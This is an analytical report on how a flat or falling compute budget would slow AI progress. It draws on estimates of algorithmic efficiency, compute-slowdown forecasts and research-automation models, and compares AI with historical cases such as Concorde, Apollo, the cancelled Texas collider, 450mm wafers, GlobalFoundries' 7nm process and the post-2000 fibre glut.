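The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found a gain of only about 1.6-fold a year in NanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. That figure holds the data and the size of the model fixed, so it leaves out everything developers gain from better data. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given level of capability. Developers who are catching up can train on the outputs of a stronger model. As Epoch AI points out, this reduces the compute needed to match an existing capability but doesn't help anyone exceed it, so the 60-fold rate is a poor guide to how fast a frontier developer would progress on a flat budget.

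| Yearly gain from algorithms | Pace left with flat spending | Pace left if algorithmic progress also halves |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold (Gundlach) | 39% | 27% |
| 3-fold | 53% | 33% |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI) | 67% | 38% |
| 60-fold (MIRI) | 78% | 42% |

The faster algorithms improve, the less a flat budget matters, because spending then accounts for less of past progress. But this holds only if algorithms would have improved as fast without the spending.

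There is some reason to doubt that compute efficiency grows tenfold each year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years after GPT-2, would have used compute about a million times as efficiently, yet the two models don't look that different in design. Epoch AI suggests that much of the gain came from better training data, and much of the rest from a few changes that help more as training runs get larger.

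### Whether better algorithms need more compute

The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is the clearest example of such a change. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares it with the LSTM, an older design. In training runs of 10¹⁵ operations, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM to get the same result. At 3 × 10¹⁶ operations it needed 26 times less, and the trend implies more than 20,000 times less at 10²³. A developer that adopted the transformer once and then kept enlarging its training runs would have appeared to find better algorithms every year.

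The study accounts for a total gain of 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023. Most of it came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. The rest contributed about 2.6-fold, or only 9% a year. These figures are extrapolated from experiments that used at most about 10¹⁸ operations, a hundred-thousandth of the scale the figures describe. The experiments also didn't cover post-training or better data. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than larger runs do.

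Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, a flat budget would slow overall progress much more. Compute would grow 1.4-fold a year instead of fivefold, which is 21% of the old rate on a logarithmic scale. Algorithmic progress would also fall to 21% of its old rate, and so would overall progress, whichever estimate in the table is right.

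Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, was more optimistic, concluding that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute each took to develop. Half would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100 chips.

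A flat budget at today's level would be far less restrictive than either limit, which supports his conclusion. But he counted innovations without weighting them by how much they helped, and the half that needed little compute may include few of the important ones. He also found that the compute needed for the more demanding innovations doubled every year. If that continued while a dollar bought only 1.4 times as much compute each year, a fixed budget would pay for 30% fewer such projects annually.

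Cunningham and colleagues describe the most pessimistic case with a simple formula. If A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute, capability is

min(A, T) · T.

Once A exceeds T, better algorithms bring no further gains until someone builds a larger computer. But researchers may have mostly found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected runs to grow. If budgets stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well at a fixed size, as university laboratories already do.

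### How long a slowdown would delay progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much later AI would reach given time horizons if compute grew more slowly. In their model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A. Algorithms improve only through compute spent on experiments, E:

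Y = F(A·C), and dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ.

Here β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ how much extra experiments speed up the search. If C and E grow at the same steady rate, algorithmic efficiency ends up growing at λ/β times that rate. On a logarithmic scale,

growth of Y = γ·(1 + λ/β)·growth of compute,

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1%. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon.

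Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025 using its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, and compared it with METR's time horizons for OpenAI's models. Both grew exponentially at nearly the same rate. To check that γ stays constant, they looked at Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families that each include several sizes built with the same algorithms. After an adjustment for models trained with an inefficient mix of size and data, a single slope explained about 95% of the variation within the families. They estimated γ at about 0.45, which means that ten times the training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

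The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending to 2030, as reported by The Information in September 2025, and assumes that spending then keeps growing at the final year's rate. On this path, compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028, after which its growth slows.

| Milestone | Delay caused by the slowdown |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
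| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows. Diminishing returns would lengthen the delays further. The largest models in the two families fell slightly below the straight line, and when Whitfill and colleagues let γ shrink accordingly, the delay for one-week tasks grew from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model made much less difference. With them included, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

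The forecast's inputs are now about a year old. It assumes that the time horizon doubles every seven months, but growth has been faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a later METR update, in which the time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that pace, it would grow from 2.5 hours in 2025 to one month, or about 167 working hours, around the end of 2027. That is before the slowdown in the scenario begins, so the four-year delay could disappear.

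The faster growth also casts some doubt on the model. OpenAI's total compute spending has been tripling every year, and with better chips its compute has grown about 4.2-fold a year. Under the model, the time horizon should double about every six months at that rate, but it has doubled in little more than four. Something other than OpenAI's compute, such as better post-training, probably helped. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 also predate most of the work on reasoning, so their γ may not apply to current models.

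If γ is nonetheless about right, it shows what entirely flat spending would do to the time horizon.

| | Yearly growth of effective compute | Time horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| Spending keeps growing | 15-fold | 7 months |
| Flat spending, algorithms unaffected | 4.2-fold | 13 months |
| Flat spending, algorithmic progress halves | 2.4-fold | 21 months |
| Flat spending, algorithms slow in proportion to compute | 1.8-fold | 32 months |

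### AI researchers in place of larger computers

The forecast rules out the possibility that AI systems could do enough research to make up for the missing compute. Tadepalli examines this possibility with a model in which progress accelerates even though compute and human staff stay fixed. For this to happen, AI must take over research tasks quickly enough that the remaining human work doesn't hold back progress. The compute needed to run AI on each task must also fall quickly enough for a fixed number of chips to handle the growing number of tasks.

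Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return to research, which has to exceed 1. For running costs it is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research staff. In logarithmic terms these are 0.92 and 0.86 a year, which gives

0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07.

For the spread of automation, the return is

k·s·g / ((1 − σ)·0.86) ≈ 3.45.

The growth rate of the time horizon, g, is 1.93 a year, and 46% of that growth (s) comes from better software. The exponent k, which describes how quickly longer tasks become rarer, is 1.31, so each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The last input, σ, measures how easily one research task can substitute for another and is 0.61.

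Both returns exceed 1, though the first barely does. Tadepalli then drew the inputs 200,000 times from the ranges in the literature, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. In another 37%, AI took over tasks fast enough but didn't get cheap enough to run. He warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence.

Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that experiments need, while Whitfill and colleagues assume that this compute is the only thing that matters. The two results therefore contradict each other less than they seem to, and neither shows how far research can replace compute. Tadepalli's estimate of 0.92 pools four studies, one of which counts only algorithmic gains that don't depend on scale. If the estimate used that study alone, the first return would be about 0.1, and the acceleration would soon die out.

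METR tested the substitution on a small scale by paying for AI agents to speed up NanoGPT training. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People who had worked on the NanoGPT contest estimated that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and its returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' progress curve comes from a single run, and newer models may get further. For now, the result suggests that AI is better at finding easy improvements than at replacing a whole research programme.

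### Flat spending and falling spending

The calculations so far assume that growth in compute drops to 1.4-fold as soon as the budget stops growing. That is roughly true for a developer that rents chips. For the industry as a whole, the slowdown would be more gradual because most AI chips are new. Even with flat purchases, the total stock would keep growing until as many chips were retired each year as were bought.

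In the table's example, the computing power of newly bought chips has been growing 2.5-fold a year, a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power each year, and every chip lasts five years. The stock of computing power starts at 100.

| Years later | Purchases keep growing | Spending stays flat | Spending falls by three-quarters | Purchases stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 183 | 120 | 98 |
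| 2 | 625 | 298 | 145 | 95 |
| 3 | 1,563 | 455 | 177 | 85 |
| 4 | 3,906 | 664 | 211 | 61 |
| 5 | 9,766 | 929 | 232 | 0 |

If spending stayed flat, the world's stock of computing power would grow by 83% in the first year, and growth wouldn't slow to 40% a year until the fifth. Even if spending fell by three-quarters, the stock would double in four years. If purchases stopped, it would shrink by only 15% in three years.

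Existing data centres would also keep running after a crash, as long as customers paid more than the cost of electricity and staff. An owner that could no longer pay its lenders might have to sell, and the buyer could charge much less. Suppose a data centre cost $10 billion and its owner wanted a 10% annual return while recovering that cost over five years. At a 60% margin before depreciation, it would need $5 billion of revenue a year, including $2 billion for running costs. A buyer who paid $3 billion for it a year later would have the same running costs but less capital to recover, so it would need only about $3.05 billion a year over the remaining four years. A developer that survived the crash could then rent about 1.6 times as much compute with the same money, and might train a larger model than it could afford before.

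A flat budget removes only growth in spending, but a crash would eventually also weaken the other two sources of growth, better price-performance and research. Chipmakers would cancel new factories, which take years to build, so chips would be scarce when demand recovered. Price-performance would improve more slowly because better chips lower the cost of computation only if somebody buys them. Laboratories would probably dismiss researchers at the same time, because the same investors pay for staff and compute.

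Long contracts would reduce the effect at first. Anthropic has to pay for much of the capacity it has ordered to 2030 even if investors lose enthusiasm, so unless it defaulted, its compute could keep growing for several years after it stopped placing new orders.

### How a laboratory would divide a fixed budget

A laboratory with a flat budget can keep its largest training run growing quickly for a while by giving it a larger share of compute. Suppose a developer divides 100 units of research compute roughly as OpenAI did in 2024, with 10 for the final run and 90 for experiments. A year later the same money buys 140 units, so the developer can make the run five times as large and still have 90 units for experiments. The year after that, it would have 196 units, but another fivefold increase in the run would require 250. An outside observer might see no slowdown for a year and then a sharp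 one.

To protect its revenue, a developer would more likely move compute from experiments to serving customers. Amodei's example of a stable AI company implies that each dollar of compute used to serve customers supports about $3 of revenue. If a developer spending $9 billion a year on experiments moved $3 billion of that to serving customers, it could earn another $9 billion a year without making its current models worse.

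A developer that used a third less compute for experiments would have worse models later. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate, based on OpenAI's past results, that λ/β, which relates experiment compute to eventual algorithmic efficiency, is about 0.95. At that value, the developer's algorithms would eventually be about 32% less efficient than without the reduction. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, they would be about four months behind. If a flat budget had already slowed algorithmic progress to a fifth of its old rate, the same gap would take about 20 months to close. A rival that had kept up its experiments could take the developer's customers in far less time.

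Some research would probably survive the cuts because it pays for itself quickly. A method that makes a model 20% cheaper to run saves money as soon as the developer uses it, while an experiment with a new kind of model may earn nothing for years. Progress would then shift from new capabilities towards cheaper versions of existing ones.

How a developer uses a fixed budget also depends on why the budget stopped growing. If investors withdrew while customers were still waiting for capacity, the obvious choice would be to serve those customers. If customers stopped paying, extra capacity for them would earn nothing, so the developer would have spare chips for research until its contracts ran out, though less and less money to pay for the chips.

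## Technologies that stopped because the next step did not pay

AI developers are still increasing their budgets, so evidence on what happens when they stop has to come from other industries. In the five cases below, engineers knew how to take the next step, or had good reason to think they did, but the people who would have had to fund it refused.

### Faster airliners

Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France built together, entered service in 1976 and flew at twice the speed of sound. In 1962 its backers expected development to cost £70 million, but it cost at least £1.5 billion, which the two governments paid. When the aircraft first flew in 1969, 16 airlines held options to buy 74, but only the British and French state airlines bought any. The manufacturers built 20, including six for development.

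Concorde crossed the Atlantic about four hours faster than an ordinary jet and burned about three times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747. In 1997 a return ticket between New York and London cost about $8,000, more than 30 times the cheapest fare. A traveller who chose Concorde over the cheapest fare had to value each hour saved at almost $1,000. Enough travellers did that Concorde made some money on the busiest Atlantic routes. But its operators had not paid for its development, and a new aircraft would have had to recover its own development cost as well.

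Concorde's manufacturers designed a version with quieter engines and a longer range, but dropped it because Concorde was selling badly. In the United States, Congress had already ended funding for a larger and faster Boeing airliner in 1971. Concorde isn't a pure case of an economic limit, because noise also limited its market. The US government banned civil supersonic flights over land in 1973.

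Concorde made its last commercial flight in 2003. British Aerospace and Aérospatiale worked on a successor, but the project stalled in the early 2000s. The American company Boom hopes to have its Overture airliner in service around 2029, about a quarter of a century after Concorde's last commercial flight. Overture would fly at 1.7 times the speed of sound, slower than Concorde did.

### The Moon and the Texas collider

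NASA landed astronauts on the Moon six times between 1969 and 1972. It cancelled three further landings in 1970, mainly to save money, and never flew two of its fifteen Saturn V rockets. A panel led by the vice president had proposed a Moon base and a Mars landing in the 1980s, which would have more than doubled NASA's budget. President Nixon approved only the space shuttle. The United States had funded the landings to reach the Moon before the Soviet Union, and the first landing had already achieved that.

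Apollo 17, the last crewed Moon landing, cost about $450 million, or roughly $3.5 billion in today's money. Nobody travelled beyond low Earth orbit for the next half century, and the trip did not become cheaper in that time. When NASA prepared to return, its inspector general put the cost of each of the first four flights at $4.1 billion.

In 1993, Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator planned for an 87-kilometre ring under Texas, after spending about $2 billion on it. The collider would have given each proton an energy of 20 teraelectronvolts (TeV), about 20 times as much as the best existing machine. Engineers had successfully tested a string of its magnets, but the estimated cost rose from about $4.4 billion in 1987 to more than $11 billion, and foreign governments contributed little of what the project's managers had hoped for. Some scientists had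 also opposed the project, including the physicist James Krumhansl, who told Congress in 1987 that it would cost too much.

European governments paid for a smaller step. CERN, their joint laboratory, built the Large Hadron Collider in a 27-kilometre tunnel it had already dug. No collider has yet matched the energy planned for the American machine that Congress cancelled, and the Large Hadron Collider's protons have reached about 7 TeV, a third of that energy. CERN partly made up for the lower energy with a collision rate at least ten times as high as the Americans had planned, and its physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012.

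### Larger silicon wafers

Chipmakers produce many chips at once on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. They began using 200-millimetre wafers in 1991 and 300-millimetre wafers in 2001. In 2008 Intel, Samsung and TSMC aimed to start moving to 450 millimetres in 2012, according to *Intel, Samsung Electronics, TSMC reach agreement for 450 mm wafer manufacturing transition* (2008). LaPedus (2014) reported in *Is 450mm Dead In The Water?* that the new wafers would have had 2.25 times the area and were supposed to cut costs by 30%.

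The work got quite far. G450C (2013), a consortium of five chip companies working with New York State, expected suppliers to deliver more than 25 machines that year. Fudzilla's *ASML pulls plug on new generation of computer chips* reports that the consortium had committed about $825 million over five years, a little more than half of it from equipment suppliers, and that the state had pledged $200 million.

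Larger wafers threatened the revenue of toolmakers, the companies that make chipmaking machines. If a machine handles the same number of wafers per hour whatever their size, a chipmaker needs only 44% as many machines for the same output (1 ÷ 2.25). To keep its revenue, the toolmaker would have to charge 2.25 times as much per machine, and the chipmaker would then save nothing on equipment. In *What Happened To 450mm?*, LaPedus, Sperling and Derbyshire quote Dave Hemker of the toolmaker Lam Research complaining that he was investing heavily "to cut my market size in half". Memory makers also told toolmakers that they would never switch, so Lam would have had to develop machines for both sizes.

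Shang-Yi Chiang, who ran research at TSMC, gave a different explanation in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022). In his view, large manufacturers promoted larger wafers to squeeze out smaller rivals that could not fill the big factories these wafers required. By 2013 TSMC's only serious rivals were Intel and Samsung, both larger than TSMC. TSMC had 6,000 research engineers, and Chiang guessed that Intel had 8,000. If each company assigned 3,000 engineers to the new wafers, Intel would have 67% more engineers than TSMC for other work, instead of 33% more. In July 2013 he told both rivals that TSMC's priority was advanced technology. Intel soon announced the same priority, and the project ended.

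Van Gerven concludes in *TSMC pulled the plug on 450-mm wafers for fear of Intel* that competition, not cost, ended the project. But the two explanations overlap, because the project's cost included engineers whom TSMC could use better elsewhere. Chiang is also only one participant, and he was speaking nine years later about a decision he had recommended.

In 2014 some people in the chip industry still expected factories for 450-millimetre wafers between 2020 and 2025. But GlobalFoundries (2026) is building a factory in New York that should open in 2029 and will use 300-millimetre wafers.

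### Smaller transistors at GlobalFoundries

GlobalFoundries, which makes chips that other companies design, gave up on a manufacturing process that its competitors adopted. Chipmakers label each generation of process in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. In 2016 the company announced a 7 nm process that would more than double circuit density and make circuits 30% faster (Shen, 2016, *Globalfoundries unveils plan for 7nm FinFET manufacturing*). Two years later it put the process on hold indefinitely (GlobalFoundries, 2018).

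Gary Patton, GlobalFoundries' chief technology officer, said that technical problems had not caused the decision to stop 7nm development and that the first customers' designs had been on track for completion that year. Shilov and Cutress (2018), in *GlobalFoundries Stops All 7nm Development*, noted that the schedule had apparently slipped, but they too thought the deeper reasons were economic. They estimated that a new factory and another generation or two of technology would cost $10–15 billion, or about two years of the company's revenue. Its owner, the Abu Dhabi investment company Mubadala, had already spent over $20 billion on the company in ten years and was unwilling to pay for this.

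GlobalFoundries made too few wafers to spread the cost over. Its one leading-edge factory could process 60,000 a month. In an invented example where a new process costs $5 billion to develop and stays in use for four years, GlobalFoundries would have to recover about $1,700 per wafer, and a rival with five times the capacity about $350. The factory was also full of orders for an older process, so the company would have lost sales with every machine it moved to 7 nm.

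GlobalFoundries' CTO, Patton, said in *GlobalFoundries CTO on Why the Company Abandoned the “Bleeding Edge”* that each chip generation had fewer customers and higher research costs. After GlobalFoundries halted 7 nm development, only Intel, Samsung and TSMC continued, according to IEEE Spectrum's *GlobalFoundries Halts 7-Nanometer Chip Development*, and the processor designer AMD concentrated its 7 nm work at TSMC.

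The next step was very profitable for TSMC. It had revenue of $46.7 billion and a gross margin of 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*. Processes of 7 nm and newer accounted for 79% of its wafer sales. In the same quarter, GlobalFoundries had revenue of $1.9 billion and a gross margin of 30.1%.

GlobalFoundries did not necessarily make a mistake. It made a profit of $888 million in 2025, according to its annual results, although its revenue was only 10% higher than in 2017. To keep competing, it would have had to keep up with TSMC, which spent six times GlobalFoundries' annual revenue on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026. Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* gives TSMC's spending as $40.6 billion.

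### Where progress went and who continued

| What stopped | What improved instead | Who took the next step | How long it has lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner speed | Fuel use per passenger | Nobody | Since 1976 |
| Crewed Moon landings | Cost of reaching orbit | Nobody | Since 1972 |
| Collider energy beyond the cancelled machine | Collision rate | Nobody, though CERN took a smaller one | Since 1993 |
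| Wafer size | Circuit density and packaging | Nobody | Since 2001 |
| New process generations at GlobalFoundries | Specialised chips, such as those for radio | TSMC, Samsung and Intel | Since 2018, at this company only |

In every case engineers went on improving something else that somebody would pay for, though those improvements could take a long time. The space shuttle, NASA's main project after Apollo, cost about $54,500 per kilogram carried to orbit. That fell to about $2,700 only in the 2010s, with SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket.

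A few suppliers continued only where customers wanted every new generation. Designers of phones, graphics chips and servers all wanted denser circuits, so their combined demand could support TSMC. Airlines did not want more supersonic aircraft, even from a single manufacturer. No chipmaker could move to larger wafers alone, because toolmakers would not develop machines for one customer.

Technologies stopped for longest when no buyer valued the next step enough, but a new buyer can appear. After returning to TSMC in 2009, Chiang used 400 engineers and $100 million of equipment to develop a way to place processors and memory side by side on a layer of silicon. Its first customer ordered just 50 wafers a month. A Qualcomm executive told Chiang he would pay one cent per square millimetre, but it cost seven. TSMC found many buyers for a simpler version that met the lower price. Years later, the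 expensive version became essential for AI chips. In October 2026 GlobalFoundries signed a $2 billion agreement to make these silicon layers for TSMC.

These cases can't show how likely a stop is, because this section includes only technologies that stopped. In 2014 LaPedus and colleagues described extreme ultraviolet lithography, a method of printing finer circuits, as perpetually delayed. An observer might reasonably have expected it to fail along with larger wafers. But chipmakers kept paying for it, and it is now standard for the most advanced chips.

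### Optical fibre after 2000

Investors can also lose their money without the technology stopping. In the late 1990s, telecom companies laid huge amounts of optical fibre because they expected internet traffic to double every three or four months. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, that is eightfold growth, compared with 512-fold growth if traffic doubles every four months. Odlyzko considers the mistaken forecast one of the main causes of the telecom crash.

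More than 60 telecom companies went bankrupt, and the industry laid little new fibre for most of the following decade, according to Communications of the ACM. In March 2001 the bank Merrill Lynch estimated that only 3% of available US capacity was carrying traffic, as Lightwave's *Up and down with the analysts* (2001) reported. Some companies rejected such figures because the figures included fibre not yet connected to any equipment. If the estimate was right, traffic that doubled every year would have filled the capacity in about five years (2⁵ = 32). This is close to what happened, as Network Computing's *VoIP Lights Up “Dark Fiber”* (2006) reported in April 2006 that long-distance carriers were beginning to use idle fibre. They were also sending more wavelengths of light through each fibre, which increased its capacity without any digging.

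Customers never used all of the fibre laid during the telecom bubble, partly because better fibre became available. But *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble* (Magorian, 2023) says that schools, police and fire stations took over much of the early public fibre after 2009, and that most long-distance fibre should still be usable. By 2011 companies were again laying more fibre than in any year since 2000.

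An AI computing glut would be harder to wait out than a fibre glut. If compute keeps getting cheaper at the same rate, a chip left idle for five years would lose over 80% of its replacement value, so its owner would do better to rent it out cheaply right away. The buildings and power connections would keep their value much longer, and a later owner could reuse them for new chips, as some carriers pulled new fibre through old conduits.

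### How far the comparison holds for AI

AI most closely resembles the chip industry. In both, a company with few customers over whom to spread the cost of each generation may have to stop while a larger one continues. GlobalFoundries' experience suggests that a company can survive stopping by specialising in older or cheaper products, though without the leader's margins. If one AI developer stopped scaling, that would therefore be weak evidence that scaling had become unprofitable for everyone.

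AI's suppliers have more reason to support further scaling than toolmakers had to support larger wafers. Nvidia sells more chips when training runs grow, whereas Lam expected to sell fewer machines when wafers grew. A government that funded AI development to beat a rival might cut the funding once it had won, as the United States did after Apollo.

The comparison with Concorde and Apollo is weaker, because AI gets cheaper much faster than either of them did. If the next step costs k times what it would return, and its cost falls by a factor of f each year, a developer has to wait

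t = ln k / ln f years

before the step pays. The table uses the earlier estimates of how fast effective compute would get cheaper on a flat budget.

| How far the step is from paying | Chips and algorithms both improve (4.2-fold a year) | Algorithmic progress halves (2.4-fold) | Only chips improve (1.4-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs twice its return | 6 months | 9 months | 2.1 years |
| Costs 10 times its return | 1.6 years | 2.6 years | 6.8 years |
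| Costs 100 times its return | 3.2 years | 5.3 years | 13.7 years |

For a supersonic airliner, f was close to 1, so waiting did little to make it worthwhile. A stop in AI would more likely last years than decades, unless improvements in chips and algorithms also ended, which could happen if they depend on growing budgets. The formula also assumes that the value of the step stays constant. If open-weight developers caught up during the wait, the step might be worth less by the time it became affordable.

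A single AI model also serves many markets. Concorde had to attract rich travellers on a few ocean routes, while programmers, translators and analysts can all help pay for the same model. AI developers can therefore lose one group of customers and still afford the next step. But having many markets didn't protect GlobalFoundries. Its process would have served many kinds of chip, but larger rivals could sell to the same customers.

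The last difference is that a better model may help build its successor. Building Concorde gave its makers experience, but the aircraft itself could not help design the next one. Chips are a closer comparison because engineers use computers to design new ones, yet each generation still cost more to develop than the last. A developer could rely on AI to keep the next step affordable only if it sped up AI research much more than computers sped up chip design.
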